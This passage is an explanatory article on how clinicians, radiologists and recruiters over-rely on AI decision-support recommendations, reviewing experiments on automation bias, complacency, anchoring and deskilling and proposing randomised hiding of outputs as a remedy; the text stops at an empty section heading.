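# Over-reliance on AI decision support by experts, and randomised display as a remedy

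## What is over-reliance on a decision-support system?

A decision-support system is software that recommends or scores options while a person makes the final decision. Hospitals use it to propose diagnoses and drug doses, courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and employers use it to rank applicants. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain that this division of labour is appealing because a human stays in control and the pair might do better than either the person or the software alone. They add that in many studies the pair did worse than the software alone.

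An expert over-relies on a decision-support system when they accept its output even though it is wrong, or let the system make a decision that a person should make. The expert's review then no longer catches the errors it was meant to catch.

### One dose, from input to signature

In an invented hospital, software proposes doses of an antibiotic that the kidneys clear from the blood. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and doses too close together can damage the kidneys. A doctor opens the record of a man with pneumonia. The software reads his age, weight, other medicines and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys slow down. A statistical model uses these to predict how fast his body will clear the drug, and the software calculates a dose and an interval from that prediction. The screen then shows five items.

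| Displayed parameter | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Recommended dose | 1,000 mg |
| Interval | Every 12 hours |
| Risk score | 6% chance of kidney injury during treatment |
| Confidence value | 92% that the drug level will stay in the target range |
| Explanation | "Creatinine normal; weight 70 kg" |

The doctor can sign the order as it stands, change it or write her own. The hospital can show or hide each item separately, for instance showing the risk score without the dose, or the dose without the explanation. The doctor can also accept one item and overrule another.

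Now suppose the software has used a creatinine value from two days ago. This morning's value, one click away under a different tab of the record, is twice as high, so the right interval is 24 hours. The recommendation is wrong, but the confidence value shown is still 92%.

Real prescribing systems have similar weaknesses. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* mentions reliance on possibly inappropriate default doses as one source of error in electronic prescribing. The prescribers in the study themselves raised over-reliance as a risk.

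### The four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the doctor accepts or rejects it.

| | The doctor accepts | The doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: the patient gets the right dose | Under-reliance: the doctor discards a right dose |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the patient gets a wrong dose | Appropriate rejection: the doctor catches the error |

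Under-reliance is rejecting a system's output when it is right. Remedies for over-reliance can easily cause it. For example, a doctor who rejects all of the software's output never over-relies on it, but also gets no benefit from it.

The table leaves out the other half of the definition, which is delegating a decision that a person should have made. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) includes such delegation alongside the acceptance of wrong outputs. Suppose the hospital's rules allow only a specialist to set doses for newborns, but the doctor on duty signs off the software's figure without reading it. The dose may well be right, which puts the case in the top left cell, but nobody with the required training has made the decision.

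Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the bottom left cell. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten of them took the simple view, on which every accepted wrong recommendation is over-reliance. Another ten followed Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, who ask what the person would have done alone. In their procedure the participant decides, sees the advice, and decides again. If the doctor had already written "12 hours" before the screen lit up, the software merely confirmed her mistake, and they leave the case out. They count over-reliance only where she had the right interval and gave it up. Two ratios follow:

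- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.
- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on about 200 people from an online panel, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who saw bare advice, the first ratio was 72% and the second 30%, so they over-relied in 28% of the cases where over-reliance was possible and under-relied in 70% of the cases where under-reliance was possible. The participants were laypeople who scored about 55% unaided, hardly better than guessing, and the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. The figures therefore illustrate the method but are not an estimate for doctors.

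### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

The acceptance rate is the easiest number for a hospital to read from its logs. Here are three invented doctors who each received 1,000 recommendations.

| Doctor | Wrong recommendations received | Acceptance rate | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Share of wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 95% | 5 | 5 | 10% |
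| B | 50 | 95% | 45 | 45 | 90% |
| C | 300 | 80% | 10 | 110 | 37% |

Doctors A and B look the same in the log, but A lets 5 wrong doses through and B lets through 45, nine in ten of the errors she was supposed to catch. Doctor C uses a worse system, accepts less of its advice than A or B accepts from theirs, and signs 110 wrong doses. The hospital cannot tell the three apart without knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in ordinary practice nobody knows that when the doctor signs.

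The acceptance rate also overstates how far the software moves anyone. Suppose doctor A would have chosen the same dose as the software in 900 of her 1,000 cases, and kept her choice in all of them. Guo and colleagues argue that reliance has no meaning in those 900. They define a person's reliance level as a conditional probability:

γ = Pr(the final decision follows the system, given that the system's advice differs from the person's own first choice)

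Doctor A accepted 950 recommendations. In 900 of those cases her own dose already agreed with the system's, so she switched to the system's dose in 50 of the 100 cases where the two differed. Her γ is therefore 0.5, while her acceptance rate is 95%.

Guo and colleagues also object that, under the four-outcome table, accepting a wrong dose counts as over-reliance even when the doctor had good reasons to accept it, for instance when the laboratory reported a false value and everything in the record supported the recommendation. They instead compare the person's reliance level, γ, with the level an ideally rational decision-maker would reach on the same information, and speak of over-reliance only when the person's level is higher. They then split the loss in decision quality into two parts. One comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall, and the other, which they call discrimination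 loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. If doctor B, like A, would have disagreed with the software 100 times, her reliance level is also 0.5, and she and A differ only in discrimination. B needs a better way to spot bad recommendations, because accepting less advice overall would mean rejecting right doses along with wrong ones.

This definition is more careful but harder to apply, because it requires the expert's own first choice in every case and a good estimate of whether the expert or the system tends to be right when they disagree. Researchers can get both in an experiment, but seldom on a busy ward. The simpler count of accepted errors remains common, and 13 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis reported it.

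### Errors of commission and errors of omission

A doctor who signs for 12 hours because the screen recommends it makes an error of commission, which means following wrong advice. An error of omission happens when the system fails to flag a problem and the expert misses it too. Suppose the patient also takes a painkiller that strains the kidneys, and the software gives no warning. A doctor who would have spotted the combination on paper may let it pass because she takes the lack of a warning to mean that all is well.

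*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes a single experiment that produced both kinds of error. The researchers asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was plainly unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the software raised an alert about the unsafe medicine. For another three, there were no alerts, and the students knew this. For the remaining three, the software gave no alert about the unsafe medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one.

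In the simplest cases, students without alerts missed the unsafe medicine 45.8% of the time. Correct alerts cut that to 7.5%, while faulty alerts raised it to 79.2%. Because of the false alert, 69.2% of the students left out a safe medicine (an error of commission), compared with 3.3% who left one out when there were no alerts. The system had a built-in drug reference, and the students had instructions always to check alerts against it.

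The participants were students, not practising prescribers. Every faulty case also had both a missing alert and a false one, so the false alert may have drawn attention away from the unsafe medicine. But practising clinicians make commission errors too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and one in ten led to unnecessary drugs.

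### Automation bias, complacency and deskilling

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary information. The doctor shows this bias if she opens this morning's creatinine result, sees that it has doubled, and still signs the order for 12 hours. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Never opening the result would be complacent if the software used an old value once in twenty orders, but sensible if it did so once in a million.

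The literature does not consistently separate complacency from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to errors of commission after incorrect advice, and complacency to errors of omission when advice is missing. Lyell and colleagues put both kinds of error under automation bias. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposed a single attention-based model for both. The distinction is useful in practice because a log of which results a doctor opened can reveal complacency, but cannot identify a doctor who looked at the results and discounted them. Lyell and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to refute it.

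Deskilling is a decline in how well an expert performs without the system after using it. It may go unnoticed until the network is down and a doctor has to work out a dosing interval herself. If the software never erred, she could lose the skill entirely without ever signing a wrong dose. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a single decision, from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the software's judgement for one's own. Either can occur without the other, and both can lead to deskilling.

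### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Relying on a system is a behaviour, distinct from the state of mind of trusting it, although everyday speech conflates the two. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice, and notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about its source. A doctor with eleven patients waiting may doubt the dosing software but approve its recommendation anyway, while a colleague who thinks highly of the software may overrule it because he knows the patient. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, add another motive for relying on a system, the wish to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

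The hotel-review experiment suggests that reliance can change without a change in reported trust. Half of the participants saw the advice with an explanation that highlighted the words that most influenced the software's verdict. They took up correct advice in 39% of the cases where they had first been wrong, compared with 30% in the other group, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was nearly the same, 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without, so a trust questionnaire would have missed any change in reliance. To find out whether its doctors over-rely on software, a hospital has to look at what they sign, and ideally at what they would have written without the software's advice.

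Randomised display is a proposal to have the software hide some or all of its outputs at random, with a set probability, so that the expert decides those cases without them. Regularly deciding alone is meant to keep experts in practice and in the habit of checking the software's outputs, while the hidden cases let the organisation measure how well experts do unaided.

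## Why do experts come to depend on recommendations?

Experts come to depend on a decision-support system for several reasons, and laziness is seldom the main one. A busy doctor approving drug doses gives her attention to whatever seems most likely to go wrong. Checking each recommendation takes time, and it catches fewer errors as the software improves. The recommendation is often on the screen before she has formed her own view, and she rarely hears afterwards which of the doses she approved were wrong.

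### Attention moves to other tasks

Much of the evidence on attention comes from simulated cockpits. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people on a computer flight simulation. In the main version, participants did three jobs at once in four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold a set level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. The software corrected most gauge faults itself, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

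Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe the same design in more detail, with 24 participants. Every ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. For some participants, the software's reliability was constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults in every block or 9 in every block. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

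| Jobs | Software's reliability | How well people caught the faults it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Three at once | Constant | Poorly throughout |
| Three at once | Alternating | Over 80% after the fourth block |
| Gauges only | Constant or alternating | Very well, with no difference between the two |

Both groups had caught faults well in training, when they watched the gauges without the software. They began to differ after about 20 minutes of automation. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the constant group improved but never reached the other group's level.

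Participants did worse when the software was equally reliable in every ten-minute block than when its reliability changed between blocks. This was not because people overlook rare events. When reliability was constant, participants whose software caught 9 faults per block and left seven to them did about as badly as those whose software caught 14 and left two. Parasuraman and colleagues explain the effect with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A person forms a fixed view of a new device early on, and each similar encounter strengthens that view. The person then has no reason to look again unless the software's reliability changes.

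Workload matters too, since the effect vanished when participants had only the gauges to monitor. Yet those who caught more faults steered and managed fuel just as well as the others, so the constant group could apparently have checked the gauges more without doing worse at those tasks. People with a heavy workload have a reason to neglect something, and they seem to neglect whatever has become predictable.

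The set-up made neglect of the gauges somewhat more likely, because the researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel while the software monitored the gauges. They also warned that the software was not fully reliable. The 1992 report describes the participants only as adults aged 19 to 43 and does not mention flying experience. However, expertise is unlikely to prevent such neglect. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

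A doctor with a full ward and dosing software that is consistently right 19 times in 20 is in much the same position as the constant group. Her software is also more reliable than any in the experiment. The researchers suspected that complacency could do damage even when software is between 99% and 100% reliable, but they did not test such levels.

### Better software makes effort pay less

People may also check less because they have realised that checking seldom changes the answer. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modelled this choice mathematically and then tested the model on recruiters.

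In the model, a recruiter decides whether to interview a candidate, who is either suitable or unsuitable. Software gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* sets how precise the software is. At *a* = 1 the scores are pure noise. As *a* grows, suitable candidates score closer to 1 and unsuitable ones closer to 0. If *p* is the share of candidates who are suitable, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is suitable is:

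P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can go by this probability, or she can examine the résumé closely, which in the model always reveals the right answer but takes time and effort that she values at C. A right decision is worth 1. Going by the probability is therefore worth P on average if she invites the candidate and 1 − P if she rejects him, while a close examination is always worth 1 − C. She examines the résumé only when P lies between C and 1 − C, because outside that range she has too little doubt to justify the effort. More precise software pushes P towards 0 or 1, so fewer candidates fall in that range.

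Suppose that half the candidates are suitable and that C is 0.1. The formulas then give these results:

| Accuracy of the software alone | Résumés the recruiter examines | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 94% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the software's accuracy improves from 75% to 87.5%, the recruiter examines about half as many résumés and makes over 50% more errors. She is still better off, because her average payoff, which counts both accuracy and effort, rises from 0.91 to 0.94. Her employer is worse off, because it bears the errors but not the effort. This happens even though nobody in the model is careless or mistaken about the software, because the recruiter does the work of checking while her employer gets much of the benefit.

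The model assumes that a careful recruiter never errs. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and argues that with a fallible recruiter, the accuracy of final decisions would still fall before rising, but would end higher than it began. The same assumption leads to his second theorem, that people who underestimate the software make better decisions because they examine more cases. But a recruiter who often misjudges résumés could do worse by distrusting good software.

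### What happened with real recruiters

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. He paid them their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter had to judge 44 résumés for a software job by the candidate's mathematical ability alone. He built the résumés from an OECD survey that had measured adults' mathematical skills, so he knew the right answer for each one.

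He randomly assigned the recruiters to software that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, or to no software. He told those with software how accurate it was. The recruiters judged four résumés alone and eight more with their assigned software, if any, and learned after each of these twelve whether they had been right. They got no feedback on the remaining 32. The figures below cover those 32 résumés and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. For each group with software, the figure is the average of the group without software plus the estimated effect for that group.

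| Software | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Accuracy score, 1 to 10 | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The accuracy score also takes in how confident the recruiter was, so a confident error costs more than a hesitant one.

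The experiment is good evidence that people put in less time when they have better software, but weak evidence that they decide worse as a result. Recruiters with the weaker software spent over ten seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% version, a large and clear difference. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference on the ten-point score approaches or reaches the usual threshold for significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06, depending on the controls).

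Two other results fit the model poorly. The model predicts that recruiters without software will make the most effort, but they spent about 20 seconds on each résumé, ten fewer than recruiters with the 75% version. That group may have spent some of the extra time comparing the software's advice with their own reading. The number of clicks to open parts of a résumé, the other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between groups.

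The recruiters with the 85% accurate version were also right only about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. They disagreed with the software in the wrong cases. This is discrimination loss, which Guo and colleagues distinguish from following advice too often. More checking of the same quality would not have fixed this problem.

Most of the benefit of the 75% version came from recruiters who reported considerable experience. They gained 0.29 points on the ten-point score, against 0.12 for the less experienced. With near-perfect software, the experienced recruiters improved less, increasing their correct decisions by 11 percentage points, against 17 for the less experienced. Dell'Acqua concludes that experts are more willing to depart from advice, which helps when the advice is poor and hurts when it is excellent. But only 49 of the 162 recruiters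 were in the less experienced group, about a dozen for each kind of software, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

Disagreeing with a recommendation takes effort from the expert, who may also fear blame for overriding advice that turns out to be right.

### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the tendency of a value seen early to pull a later judgement towards it. A doctor who opens a record with no recommendation has to ask what dosing interval the patient needs. If the screen already shows "every 12 hours", she is more likely to ask whether 12 hours is wrong. That question is narrower, and she can stop as soon as she finds something that supports the figure, such as "creatinine normal" in the explanation. If she does adjust the recommendation, she starts from it and may not move far enough. She might cut a recommended dose of 1,000 mg to 900 mg when she would have chosen 700 mg on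 her own.

Distrusting the software only partly protects a doctor from anchoring, because she still needs a starting point for her judgment. Anchoring also affects careful people who are willing to spend the time, whereas in Dell'Acqua's model people rely on recommendations to save effort.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's analysis of how people run automated plants, helps explain why a recommendation that arrives early is hard to challenge. Bainbridge points out that operators who control a process by hand carry a working picture of it in their heads, made up of predictions and decisions they have already made. This picture takes time to build, and some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has only minimal information to go on. Similarly,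 a doctor who works out a dose herself learns along the way which results are recent and what worries her about the patient. If she starts from a finished recommendation, she may have none of this knowledge to judge it against.

The experiments on faulty advice show that seeing it changes decisions, but most cannot show how much of the change is due to anchoring. In the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues, students who left out a safe medicine after a false alert might have anchored on the alert, trusted it or wanted to save time. To isolate anchoring, researchers have to compare the effects of the same advice given before and after people form a judgement.

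In many studies of reliance, including *Adjust for Trust* (2025) and those using the procedure of Schemmer and colleagues, participants solve each problem alone before they see the software's prediction. This shows who changed their mind, but it also gives every participant a view of their own to defend. A doctor on a ward where the recommendation appears as soon as she opens the record has no chance to form her own view first, so reliance may well be higher there than these experiments suggest.

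### Errors that nobody reports back

People who trust software too much can correct this only by finding out when it was wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants learn after each final decision whether they and the software were right, and then rate their trust from 0 to 10. Advice that led them into an error is likely to lower the rating, and the lower trust carries over to the next problem.

People can quickly learn how much to rely on advice when feedback is prompt and clear. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received advice from a language model and saw the correct answer after each question. Within a few rounds, they had matched their reliance to the model's accuracy. The paper adds that such feedback may be uncommon outside the laboratory, and may be rarest where over-reliance is most worrying.

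Feedback on a drug dose is slow and ambiguous. If a doctor approves a dose every 12 hours when the patient needed one every 24, the patient's kidneys may cope. If they do not, the damage may show up days later, when another team is treating the patient, and the patient's infection could also have caused it. Even the flight simulation had a weak version of this problem. When a participant caught a fault, the gauge visibly returned to the centre, but a missed fault cleared itself after ten seconds.

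Experts who check fewer recommendations get worse feedback on how often the recommendations are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a doctor checks 100 of them at random. She will find about five errors. If she remembers this as five errors in 1,000 recommendations, she will think the error rate is 0.5% when it is 5%. She then has an apparent reason to check even less, and will find even fewer errors.

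*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin, who found that people with little feedback fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance. Without outcomes to go by, people may judge the software by whether it agrees with them. A doctor may trust it more each time it gives the dose she had in mind, even though both could be making the same mistake. She may also lose faith in it when it disagrees with her and is right.

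### Does reliance grow with use?

These mechanisms suggest that reliance should rise the longer people use a system. The evidence is mixed.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust a system more over time even though they recognised its flaws. Their growing trust does not prove that they accepted more wrong advice. The same paper cites experiments with repeated legal decisions, in which trust varied with the system's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of its errors. These results suggest that trust can fall as well as rise.

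In the flight simulation, the gap between the two groups widened over two hours, in large part because the alternating group got better at catching faults while the constant group stayed poor at it. The constant group's complacency set in early and persisted, unlike complacency that builds slowly over months.

Dell'Acqua compared the first 16 of the 32 scored résumés with the last 16 and found that the effect on accuracy did not grow. The advantage of the 75% version over no software was 0.30 points on the ten-point scale in both halves. The extra time recruiters spent with that version fell from 12.5 to 7.8 seconds per résumé. They may have come to rely on it more, grown tired or become faster at the task. The job took about an hour, which is too short to reveal a habit that forms over a year.

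In the language-model experiment, people matched their reliance to the model's accuracy once they knew the answers, so repeated use does not necessarily increase reliance. It seems to increase reliance when errors are rare or hard to see, and to correct it when people promptly learn what they got wrong.

### When checking less is reasonable

No expert can verify everything, and a hospital that demanded it would lose most of the benefit of the software. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and also had to check the computer. A check is worth making when

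chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose opening this morning's creatinine result takes two minutes and always reveals an outdated value. If one order in twenty uses an outdated value, the doctor prevents one wrong dose for every 40 minutes she spends checking, which is a good use of her time if the dose could damage someone's kidneys. If only one order in a million does, preventing one wrong dose takes about 33,000 hours, and her patients would be better off if she spent that time on almost anything else.

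Sometimes experts check too much. The recruiters with near-perfect software knew it was right in over 99% of cases, but still departed from about 15% of its recommendations. Almost every departure was an error, and accepting the advice would also have been faster.

Cutting back on checks is a mistake when the true error rate is high, as in the flight simulation where the software missed seven faults in sixteen. It is also a mistake when the expert misjudges the error rate, which is likely if she gets little feedback or if the software has changed since she last judged it. Even a correct average can mislead. An outdated creatinine value does little harm to a patient whose kidneys are stable, but it can be dangerous for one whose kidneys are failing. A doctor who checks the value for every unstable patient and skips it for stable ones will therefore miss fewer harmful errors than one who saves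 the same amount of time by cutting her checks equally for everybody.

### The practice that automation takes away

The calculation above treats each case on its own and leaves out a delayed harm. A doctor who works out fewer doses herself gets less practice at a skill she needs to recognise a wrong dose.

Bainbridge made this argument about chemical plants and other automated processes, where software handles normal running and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now be inexperienced at manual control. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people easily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet operators take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than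 usual. She warned that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Watching the system is no substitute for practice. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not stay visually attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Following the computer's advice does not solve it either, because this gives the operator, in her words, "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

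Her paper is based on earlier research and observation, not on a new experiment. Decision support also differs from a control room, because a doctor still sees the patient and signs each order, and may keep some practice that a plant operator loses. Short breaks from manual work seem harmless. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 young adults alternate between doing a task by hand and leaving it to the software, in ten-minute blocks, and found no lasting drop in performance when they returned to manual control. Researchers would need to measure directly whether months of routine use erode an expert's skill.

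If Bainbridge is right, people who supervise the best software need the most practice, because they so rarely have to step in. She proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator where this is impractical.

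## How often do experts follow wrong advice, and why does it endanger safety?

In experiments, experts have failed to catch between about one in six and four in five of the wrong recommendations they reviewed. The lowest rate was among intensive-care doctors shown dangerously wrong doses, and the highest was among inexperienced radiologists shown wrong mammogram readings. Most of the experiments were in medicine, and the nearest comparison from another field is Dell'Acqua's test of recruiters.

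### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next, and the radiologist chose a category. The researchers had simulated the AI, so they controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

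| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, reported in its press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that the very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average. Even this group misread more than half of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong AI suggestions.

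These figures do not measure how often radiologists followed wrong advice, because a radiologist who answered wrongly might have rejected the suggestion and chosen another wrong category, or might have made the same mistake alone. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so the experiment cannot separate these possibilities. The radiologists also did not copy blindly, since all three groups rejected right suggestions in nearly a fifth of cases. The inexperienced group was especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, an error that could lead to unnecessary tests.

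### The same advice from a colleague or a machine

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested whether doctors treat a machine's advice differently from a colleague's. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight X-rays with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, rated the advice and made a final diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all eight, but the researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

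The stated source of the advice made no significant difference to the doctors' accuracy. But radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other doctors were about 38 points more accurate. Radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality, yet it swayed their diagnoses as much as other advice did. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

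| | Caught both errors | Caught one | Caught neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 17% | 41% | 42% |

On these figures, radiologists caught about half of the wrong suggestions and the other doctors 38%. Gaube and colleagues call doctors who caught neither error "susceptible" and those who caught both "critical". Two errors per doctor are too few to show that these are lasting traits. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of catching each error, chance alone would lead 25% to catch both, 50% to catch one and 25% to catch neither, which is close to the actual split. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible.

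Wrong advice was also especially damaging when the problem lay where doctors often overlook it, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Doctors need help most with these X-rays, but they also find it hard to notice when that help is wrong.

### How many of the mistakes does the advice cause?

Gaube and colleagues gave every doctor advice in every case, so their experiment, like the one with mammograms, cannot show how many of the mistakes the doctors would have made alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this directly in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. An AI assistant followed every conversation and generated possible diagnoses, but displayed them only in randomly chosen consultations.

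When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 38.8% of the time if the suggestion was hidden and 55.8% of the time if it was displayed. Counting every match as over-reliance would therefore have exaggerated the effect of the advice about threefold, since only 17 of the 56 percentage points could be due to the display. That difference may itself be due to chance (p = 0.09). The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%, although the doctors without it had no other reference tools. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

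A study of errors of omission found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 screening mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the comparison with unaided reading makes it stronger evidence than a count of wrong answers.

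Clinicians also did worse with wrong advice than with no advice in the vignette study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The 457 participants came from 13 US states and included nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. They assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases had no AI prediction and served as the baseline (HealthDay News, 2023). Six others had a prediction from either a standard model or a systematically biased one.

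*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw standard predictions with explanations, and fell 11.3 points below it when they saw biased predictions. Adding explanations to the biased predictions did not solve the problem. By a rough calculation, the gain and loss cancel out when about 28% of predictions are biased. Below that share, clinicians would be more accurate on average with the software than without it, but less accurate for the patients with biased predictions.

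### Trained doctors and a language model

Doctors who know that AI makes mistakes still accept some of those mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies errors that are subtle but that trained doctors should be able to identify.

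About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% in the group with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

That gap understates the effect on the flawed cases, because the scores cover all six cases, three of which were the same for both groups. If doctors did equally well on the three sound cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, and the trial can't separate the two because no group worked without the model. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had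 taken it, which left no untrained doctors for comparison.

Doctors with access to a good model do not always adopt its answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual reference tools alone or those tools plus GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Doctors would have scored much higher by copying its answers. The trial did not establish why they didn't, but they may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Radiologists also sometimes give AI predictions too little weight.

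### Doctors who stopped dangerous doses

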